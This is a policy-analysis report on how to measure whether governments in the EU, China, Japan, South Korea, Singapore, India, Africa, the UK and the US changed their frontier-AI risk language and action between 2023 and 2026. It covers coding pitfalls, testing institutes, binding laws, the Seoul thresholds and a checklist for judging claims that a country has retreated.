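Comparing different types of document can show large changes that never happened. The 2023 initiative has a sentence on human control and the AI Plus opinions do not, so China seems to have lost interest in the subject. Comparing the AI Plus opinions with version 2.0 of the standards committee's framework, published less than three weeks later, would suggest sudden alarm in Beijing.

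The division between international and domestic documents isn't always clear, either. A domestic committee wrote the safety framework, but published it in English as well as Chinese and presented the first version as a way of carrying out the global initiative. A researcher who classified it as international would find that China warns foreigners about loss of control while telling its own officials to adopt AI quickly, whereas one who classified it as domestic would find Chinese experts warning Chinese companies.

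Searching in Chinese also produces false hits. *Shikong*, the word for loss of control, also appears in version 2.0 in a passage about losing control of knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. That passage belongs under severe harm. *Kekong* ("controllable") is even less reliable, because Chinese officials often use the phrase *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable") for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

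### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's AI Strategy 2022 and the AI Basic Plan that its cabinet adopted in December 2025 are both plans for the whole government, and the text to code is in Japanese. AI Strategy 2022 gives prominence to protecting people from pandemics and large-scale disasters. A translator might well use the word "catastrophe" there, but the strategy describes AI as a way to help with these emergencies, not as a cause of them. The AI Basic Plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and it also supports the country's AI Safety Institute. As in Australia, a coder who requires a stated danger wouldn't count support for an institute as safety testing.

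Searching for *anzen*, the Japanese word for safety, returns passages on defence because the term for national security is *anzen hosho*. It also misses the AI Safety Institute, whose official Japanese name uses a version of the English word "safety".

South Korea published its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in December 2019. In September 2024 the government set out only an outline of a new national strategy. The closest current counterpart to the 2019 strategy is the Korea AI Action Plan, which a presidential committee released in draft in December 2025. Even with a final text of that plan, a comparison would start from a document published about four years before the Bletchley summit.

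Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*), national security (*anbo*) and information security (*boan*). English translations usually render the last two as "security", which makes them harder to code than the original. These distinctions are also harder to code in Chinese than in Korean, because *anquan* can cover all three.

Singapore's strategies are in English, which avoids the translation problem. The first, from November 2019, lists "safety and security" as a priority area, but the project in that area aimed to speed up border clearance. The second, National AI Strategy 2.0, came out in December 2023, a month after Singapore endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Comparing the two would show how the government's wording changed up to 2023, but this report covers 2023 to 2026. The second strategy would be a good baseline if the government published a successor.

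Until then, the Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is a poor substitute for a national strategy. It lists research priorities, including keeping control of advanced AI, but scientists from many countries wrote it for other researchers. Treating it as Singapore's latest strategy would show a sharp rise in frontier-risk language that came almost entirely from the change of authors.

### India before the New Delhi summit

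India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are more explicit about loss of control than the New Delhi declaration, which came out of the summit India hosted three months later. A committee drafted the guidelines for the IT ministry, which published them in English as voluntary guidance. They list loss of control over AI systems among the risks, along with malicious use and threats to national security. The declaration doesn't mention any of these, except perhaps in a vague phrase about "security aspects".

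A strict coder might hesitate over the guidelines because the committee didn't specify how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it. But unlike the declaration, the passage does mention the danger of losing control.

One of the two documents is national guidance and the other is a joint text, so they aren't comparable as earlier and later statements of India's position. Counting them that way would make India appear to retreat within three months.

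Indian officials' own ministry had just published guidance on loss of control, so the declaration's lack of frontier-risk language can't be because they had never considered the subject. India may have preferred to leave it out, either because it had other priorities for the summit or because it expected objections.

A proper comparison for India would need two national strategies. The government's think tank, NITI Aayog, published one in 2018 that concentrated on health, agriculture, education, cities and transport. The guidelines don't replace that strategy, and it predates the 2023 to 2026 period covered here.

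### Thirteen African strategies

Iluobe and Selvan assessed the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union in July 2026. They rated how prominently each one deals with ethics, governance and risk. Every document scored high for emphasis on development, but the safety ratings varied widely.

| Safety rating | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
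| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Where the strategies covered safety, the risks were overwhelmingly near-term ones, such as disinformation, privacy violations, biased algorithms, cybersecurity threats and job losses. Nigeria's rating was based partly on its formal framework for assessing risks. Kenya's government wrote about foreign control of data and the power of technology platforms. None of the strategies contained much about the risks from increasingly capable frontier systems.

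Iluobe and Selvan write in their findings that structural risks, their category for longer-term dangers, receive "little attention", but in their conclusion they write that these risks are "seemingly given no attention at all". The difference matters because a government that wrote even one sentence about losing control of AI could later drop it. Morocco is the country most worth checking by hand, because they found that it had gone further than any other in emphasising the risks of advanced AI.

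A warning about AI and biological weapons wouldn't fit either the proximate or the structural category very well, so the ratings can't replace a count of frontier-risk language.

The study rates speeches and press releases separately from strategies, which helps show the effect of document type. Nine countries have safety ratings for both categories. In four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), the rating is lower for speeches than for the strategy, and Ethiopia's drops from medium-high to low. South Africa's rating is slightly higher for speeches, and the other four countries' ratings are the same. Someone who compared Ethiopia's strategy with a later speech by its prime minister would therefore find a clear decline even if the government's views had not changed.

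The focus on near-term harms in African strategies doesn't show that governments there consider frontier risk unimportant. Iluobe and Selvan discuss the view that safety is a luxury for countries with urgent shortages in health, education and infrastructure. They accept part of it, but point out that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already causing harm in Africa. They also suggest a more practical explanation, that near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit existing regulations, while worries about advanced AI are hard to turn into specific policies. A government might therefore take such worries seriously and still have no policy on them to include in its strategy.

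### The missing baseline

A country that never wrote about frontier risk can't have retreated from it, which is easy to forget when summarizing many countries.

Suppose a dataset covers 20 governments, of which six wrote about frontier risk in their 2023 strategies and 14 never did. By 2026, three of the six have stopped. The relevant figure is 3 out of 6, or 50%, because only those six had frontier-risk language to drop. Accurate figures based on all 20 governments can sound like a collapse (17, or 85%, now have no such language) or like stability (only 3, or 15%, reduced it).

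Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Using that warning as the baseline for their national strategies would wrongly suggest that all three had since stopped writing about such dangers. The British government had organised the declaration, and the African study gives no sign that the three countries were writing much about these dangers themselves.

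A change in frontier-risk language can be measured only if there is an earlier document to compare. Even if that document contains no such language, a researcher can detect an increase. The six Gulf strategies that Albous and colleagues compared have no such baseline, because there is only one for each state. The same team cites more than 94 countries that had created or were implementing a national AI strategy by April 2024. Any worldwide percentage will therefore depend heavily on how it treats governments without a baseline, which should be classed separately.

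### Classification of the EU, Asian and African documents

| Government | Documents and language to code | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Startups communication (2024); AI Continent Action Plan and Apply AI Strategy (2025); English | Steady, close to zero | One frontier-risk sentence in 2024 and none in 2025. "Frontier" became common, but as a goal. |
| France | National strategy (2018, 2021 and 2025 phases); French | Not comparable | The earlier phases predate 2023, and the 2024 report is the work of outside experts. |
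| China, international | Global initiative (2023); global action plan (2025); Chinese | Steady at zero | Both have only a general principle of human control. |
| China, technical | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) and version 2.0 (2025); Chinese | Risen on loss of control; steady on severe harm | Closest matched pair, but it starts in 2024 and has no full count. |
| China, development | State Council plan (2017); AI Plus opinions (2025); Chinese | Not comparable | The earlier plan predates frontier AI as a policy subject. |
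| Japan | AI Strategy 2022; AI Basic Plan (2025); Japanese | Not comparable | Similar in kind, but the earlier strategy predates 2023. |
| South Korea | National strategy (2019); AI Action Plan (draft, 2025); Korean | Not comparable | The baseline is too early, and a draft can't complete a pair. |
| Singapore | National strategies (2019 and 2023); English | Not comparable | The second strategy is a good baseline without a successor. |
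| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025); New Delhi declaration (2026); English | Not comparable | National guidance against a joint text. |
| 13 African countries and the African Union | Strategies and frameworks available in mid-2026; various languages | No baseline | One assessment at one point in time, with little or no frontier-risk language. Morocco needs a separate check. |

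## Comparing the words with what governments did

Only three of the governments considered here can be compared on both language and action. The UK and the EU, whose recent strategies contain little frontier-risk language, did more about frontier risk than the United States, whose AI Action Plan contains explicit warnings about it. Three cases can't establish a general pattern, but they show that a language score is a poor substitute for a record of what governments did.

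### Four measures of action

Researchers should define government action separately from language and, ideally, have different coders score it. Those coders shouldn't see the language scores, because someone who already believes that a country has retreated on frontier risk may give it less credit for a half-finished law.

| Measure | What to record | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | A national or EU law, in force on the cut-off date, under which developers of frontier models must assess, reduce or report a danger in the codebook | Bills, voluntary codes, duties that fall only on users of AI |
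| Testing body | A public body with a written mandate to test frontier models for such dangers | University groups, industry associations |
| Budget and staff | The body's own annual budget and headcount, with the year | Wider spending packages, free access to models from companies |
| Published tests | Results for at least one named model in the past 12 months, or zero if the body has since stopped publishing | Plans for tests, tests of ordinary performance |

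The cut-off date for this comparison is 1 December 2026. A government counts as active if it has a binding duty in force or a body that publishes tests. Budget and staff help explain the score but don't affect it, because no obvious budget level separates a serious institute from a token one.

### The UK's institute without a law

Britain's testing body has had four names. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that it started as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and then the AI Safety Institute. Its renaming as the AI Security Institute in February 2025 attracted far more comment than the earlier changes.

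The AI Security Institute kept publishing tests under its new name. In one recent comparison, it found that two leading open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This comparison counts as a published test, but the institute's experiments on how chatbots persuade people don't, because persuasion isn't one of the codebook's dangers.

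The institute's budget is harder to record because sources give figures for different things. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 Budget included an extra £120 million for the institute. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a press release about remarks by Prime Minister Andy Burnham, instead mentions £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, itemises £415 million of AI security spending, including the institute's £120 million. Crediting the institute with the whole package would more than triple its new funding. Alongside the package, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the government may one day have to regulate, are donating credits and access worth up to £200 million for biosecurity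 work.

Britain has no binding duty to record. A House of Commons committee found in November 2026 that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute isn't a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. It therefore has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, hear about an incident, or get a company to act when the two disagree about safety. (Open-weight models are an exception as far as access goes, since the institute can download them like anyone else.)

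Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that the UK government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most advanced AI and had not yet done so. Breese (2026) wrote in October that ministers still could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but even in force it would not count under these definitions, because its duties would fall on hospitals, power companies and data centres, not on developers for what their models can do.

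### The American institute after two new names

The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Araujo and colleagues reported the same figure for 2024–25, when Joe Biden was president and the name still included "Safety", so its annual funding has not changed.

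The rest of the centre's record is worse. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and a successor resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports on models' safety had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

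The White House's unpublished framework for testing frontier models earns no points either. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had finished it by 3 August without disclosing the metrics or the start date. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, adds that it covers hacking capabilities. The framework doesn't count as a binding duty because it is voluntary, or as published tests because the results are secret. The White House Accord of 29 September fails because it is also voluntary.

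Another American programme shows why the definition of a test has to be narrow. In July 2026, the standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, announced an "AI Technology Evaluation". Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in select areas. A coder would have to know the areas before counting any results, because performance in an area such as summarising documents has nothing to do with frontier risk.

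Because of the secrecy, this measure could miss real action. Government staff may be testing dangerous models every week and telling only the companies and the White House. But outsiders cannot check, and a score that credited unverifiable work would be useless. In October the Federation of American Scientists made a similar complaint about AI policy generally, warning in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) against relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

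State law also complicates the comparison. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Most of the leading American developers are based there, so the law affects much of the industry. But it isn't federal policy, so it would be odd to count it when judging whether the national government retreated.

### The EU, South Korea and China

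The EU scores on law because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching them. A delay to the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, wouldn't change this score.

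The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for these models and has a unit for AI safety. It has the power to evaluate models, but that alone doesn't show that it has published an evaluation. Araujo and colleagues recorded €46.5 million in setup funding, which isn't comparable with the budgets of the British or American institutes because the office has much wider responsibilities.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks over each model's life. That meets the definition, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. The score treats the Korean and European laws alike, so the maximum penalty is worth listing next to the score. South Korea also has an AI Safety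 Institute, founded in November 2024.

China is difficult to score. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo security assessments. These are binding, but they deal mainly with content, including political content, so they don't count as a frontier-risk duty. It is less clear whether China has a public testing body. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in a Chinese AI Safety Network launched in 2024, and couldn't tell whether the projects it listed were its own. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that by 2025 there was also an AI Safety Association with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai. The fairest entry for public testing is "unclear", because a zero would imply that someone had established that China has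 no state testing.

| Government | Binding duty | Testing body | Budget and staff | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | About $80 million a year (2026); dozens of researchers (2024) | Yes |
| United States | No federal duty | Yes | $10 million a year (2026); about a dozen staff (2024) | Stopped |
| EU | Yes | Yes, within a regulator | €46.5 million setup funding | None counted |
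| South Korea | Yes, with fines on hold | Yes | Not scored | Not scored |
| China | Not on frontier risk | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

According to the Associated Press, the UK figure is eight times the American one. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed the British institute's funding as £100 million until 2030. That total covers several years, so it is not directly comparable with the American figure of $10 million a year.

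### Language and action in one table

For language, the table uses each government's latest strategy or action plan.

| | Binding duty or published tests | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit frontier-risk language** | | United States |
| **Little or none** | United Kingdom, EU | |

South Korea belongs in the left-hand column, but its row is undecided because its current plan was only a draft when last coded. China can't be placed in either a row or a column because its action score is unclear and its language score depends on whether the coded document is the State Council's development plan or the standards committee's safety framework.

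The positions depend on the scoring rule. If the left-hand column required both a law and published tests, the UK and the EU would move to the right, leaving it empty. Counting California's law would move the US to the left. Counting every test from the past 12 months, even if the body that published it has since stopped publishing, would probably do the same. The US position is therefore the least certain, and anyone using the table should state these scoring choices.

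The rows can also go out of date quickly. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* On 30 November, he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction, and he called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. His remarks are among the most explicit about loss of control from any British prime minister. He also wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

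His remarks aren't a strategy, so the UK stays in the bottom row. If he publishes a strategy that uses the same language, the UK will move up without having passed any binding rules.

### What became of the Seoul thresholds

The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit had less than nine months before the Paris summit to prepare their proposals on thresholds for severe risks. They had also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks.

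No government or group of governments appears to have published shared thresholds before the Paris summit. Some preparatory work took place, including a public consultation on thresholds by the OECD in 2024. The Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds.

When the UK co-hosted the Seoul summit, its technology secretary said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, the first of which was missing definitions of harms and risk thresholds. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee heard that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

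The ministers had set out to define what a model would have to be able to do before its risk became severe. Company safety frameworks and government rules have only partly achieved this. By the time of the Paris summit, the biggest American developers had published frameworks containing thresholds, as they had pledged at Seoul, though xAI's was only a draft. The companies wrote these thresholds themselves. The EU and South Korea have numerical thresholds in their rules, but these determine which models need scrutiny, not which capabilities would make the risk severe. The EU presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic), and South Korea's figure is ten times higher. The EU had also settled its figure before the ministers met.

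The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate", "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". Even complete success would have produced only proposals, so it would be slightly unfair to say that governments broke a promise to set thresholds. The UK government's press release made the plan sound firmer, but a coder should score the signed text and record the result as "ambition not met".

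The same ministers also looked forward to the final version of the international scientific report on AI safety, which was due before the same summit and came out on time, in January 2025. The report probably fared better than the thresholds because it had a chair, a panel and a government paying for it, and because it could describe disagreements without resolving them. The thresholds had no named lead, and governments would have had to agree on what level of danger was unacceptable.

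Paris was also a bad place to present proposals. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was there, recalls that people discussed companies' safety frameworks in hastily arranged hotel meetings and the scientific report in a back room. He cites a report in The Times that the US had insisted on a statement that did not mention existential risk, environmental impacts or the UN. But the leaked January draft already lacked any warning of catastrophe, so the demand may have made no difference on that point.

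### Are declarations cheap talk?

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. A declaration on AI comes close. A government that fears a catastrophe has a reason to sign one, but so does a government that only wants to be included in the discussions and get good publicity.

A signature on a declaration is evidence that a government is worried about frontier risk only if some governments would refuse to sign. Suppose half of all governments are seriously worried. If 95% of the worried ones and 90% of the others would sign, the chance that a signatory is worried is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%, barely higher than the 50% we started with. If the text created a burdensome duty, and 95% of the worried governments but only 20% of the others signed, the chance would be 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.10), or about 83%.

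The history of the summits fits this argument fairly well. The same countries endorsed a warning of catastrophe at Bletchley and a declaration without one in New Delhi, and nobody faced obvious consequences for missing the target on thresholds. But anyone who dismisses the Bletchley Declaration as empty can't also treat the omission in New Delhi as proof of a retreat, because dropping a warning that carried little commitment would also mean little.

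The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a 1982 model that cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, can carry information when the sender's and receiver's interests overlap enough. Governments that all want to avoid an AI-assisted epidemic have some reason to be honest with one another, even if they compete over chips.

Defenders of declarations usually argue that a text can set an agenda, lead to new institutions and give critics something to hold governments to. The Seoul Statement of Intent is a good test of this because its signatories wanted something concrete, an international network for the science of AI safety. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the statement. It has since been renamed and has continued under a new American president.

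The statement can't have caused the institutes it praised, because Britain, the US and Japan had all created theirs before the Seoul summit, the EU had its AI Office, and Canada had announced funding. It could have influenced later ones, such as South Korea's, and it gave them a common project. The summits also served as deadlines, since ministers like to have something to announce. Araujo and colleagues observed that governments used both of the first two summits to announce news about their institutes.

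Signing the statement didn't commit a government to join the network. Germany and Italy signed but weren't among its first members, while Kenya joined without having signed.

The network has carried out only part of its plan. The UK government's copy of the statement lists joint evaluations, shared technical resources and incident monitoring among the possible steps. Several institutes have tested models together, but monitoring is less developed, and the Commons committee heard in 2026 that arrangements for reporting incidents were still fragmented.

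The G7's 2023 code of conduct was voluntary, but it led to a framework, run by the OECD, through which companies report on their safety practices. According to Brookings, that framework came into use at the Paris summit, and a second version is on the way. Yet frontier-risk language disappeared from the joint statement at that same summit.

The companies' Seoul pledges have been more useful to critics than the governments' statement. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledge by releasing a model before publishing details of its safety tests. They could do that because the company had promised something specific. It is much harder to hold a government to the ministers' "ambition" on thresholds, since no single government was responsible for it.

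The British institute is the best evidence that the institutions governments build matter more than the declarations they sign. On 29 November 2026 it sent Burnham a letter, which he cited to MPs the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems. Although its name no longer included "Safety", the institute helped to put loss of control back into a prime minister's speech. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before probably also helped to change Burnham's mind.

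### When silence isn't abandonment

A government may stop writing about a danger because a dedicated law or institute now covers it. The EU's investment plans, for example, don't need to repeat what developers must do under the AI Act.

Even some people who worry about frontier risk recommended leaving it out of summit declarations. After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against steering the next summit back to Bletchley's goals. He thought that combining extreme risk with inclusion, current harms and economic growth would produce a watered-down text, and that security risks needed a separate channel run with technical experts. A count of frontier-risk language in the New Delhi declaration would still have found zero if governments had followed his advice fully.

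Missing signatures can mislead in the same way. China isn't listed on the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but the UK government recorded that Chinese representatives attended in person and joined that day's discussions on AI safety.

The claim that the work has moved elsewhere can also be an excuse. In the American case, the work could have moved to a specialist centre, which kept the same budget but then stopped publishing. Anyone who claims that a government is still working on frontier risk after going quiet about it should be able to name the body or law responsible and something it has produced since. The British institute meets this standard. The EU's rules also meet it, as law, but the Commission's powers to impose fines are only months old, so it's too early to know how firmly it will use them.

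### A checklist for claims of retreat

A published claim that a country has retreated can be right about the wording but wrong about the policy, or the reverse. The first five questions can be used to check the claim about wording, and the rest to check the conclusions drawn from it.

1. **Whose words are they?** A joint declaration isn't evidence of one signatory's position, and company pledges aren't government commitments.
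2. **Are the documents of the same kind?** A white paper on regulation and a plan for growth aren't.
3. **Did the earlier document contain frontier-risk language?** If not, there was nothing to retreat from.
4. **What exactly did the author count?** "Safety" may refer to bias, welfare or an institute's name, and a search may miss "security", "oversight" or "SI".
5. **Would another reasonable choice of document reverse the result?** If so, the claim should give both results.
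6. **Is there a binding duty in force, and can anyone enforce it?** Check the date on which penalties begin as well as the date of the law.
7. **What has the testing body published in the past year?** A new name is weak evidence in either direction. Results for named models are much better.
8. **Is the money really for frontier testing?** Separate the institute's budget from the package around it, and annual figures from multi-year totals.
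9. **What did the government actually promise?** Read the signed text, not the press release, and look for a named lead and a deadline.
10. **When does the evidence stop?** A claim based on British texts from before 30 November 2026 misses the prime minister's warning about loss of control.
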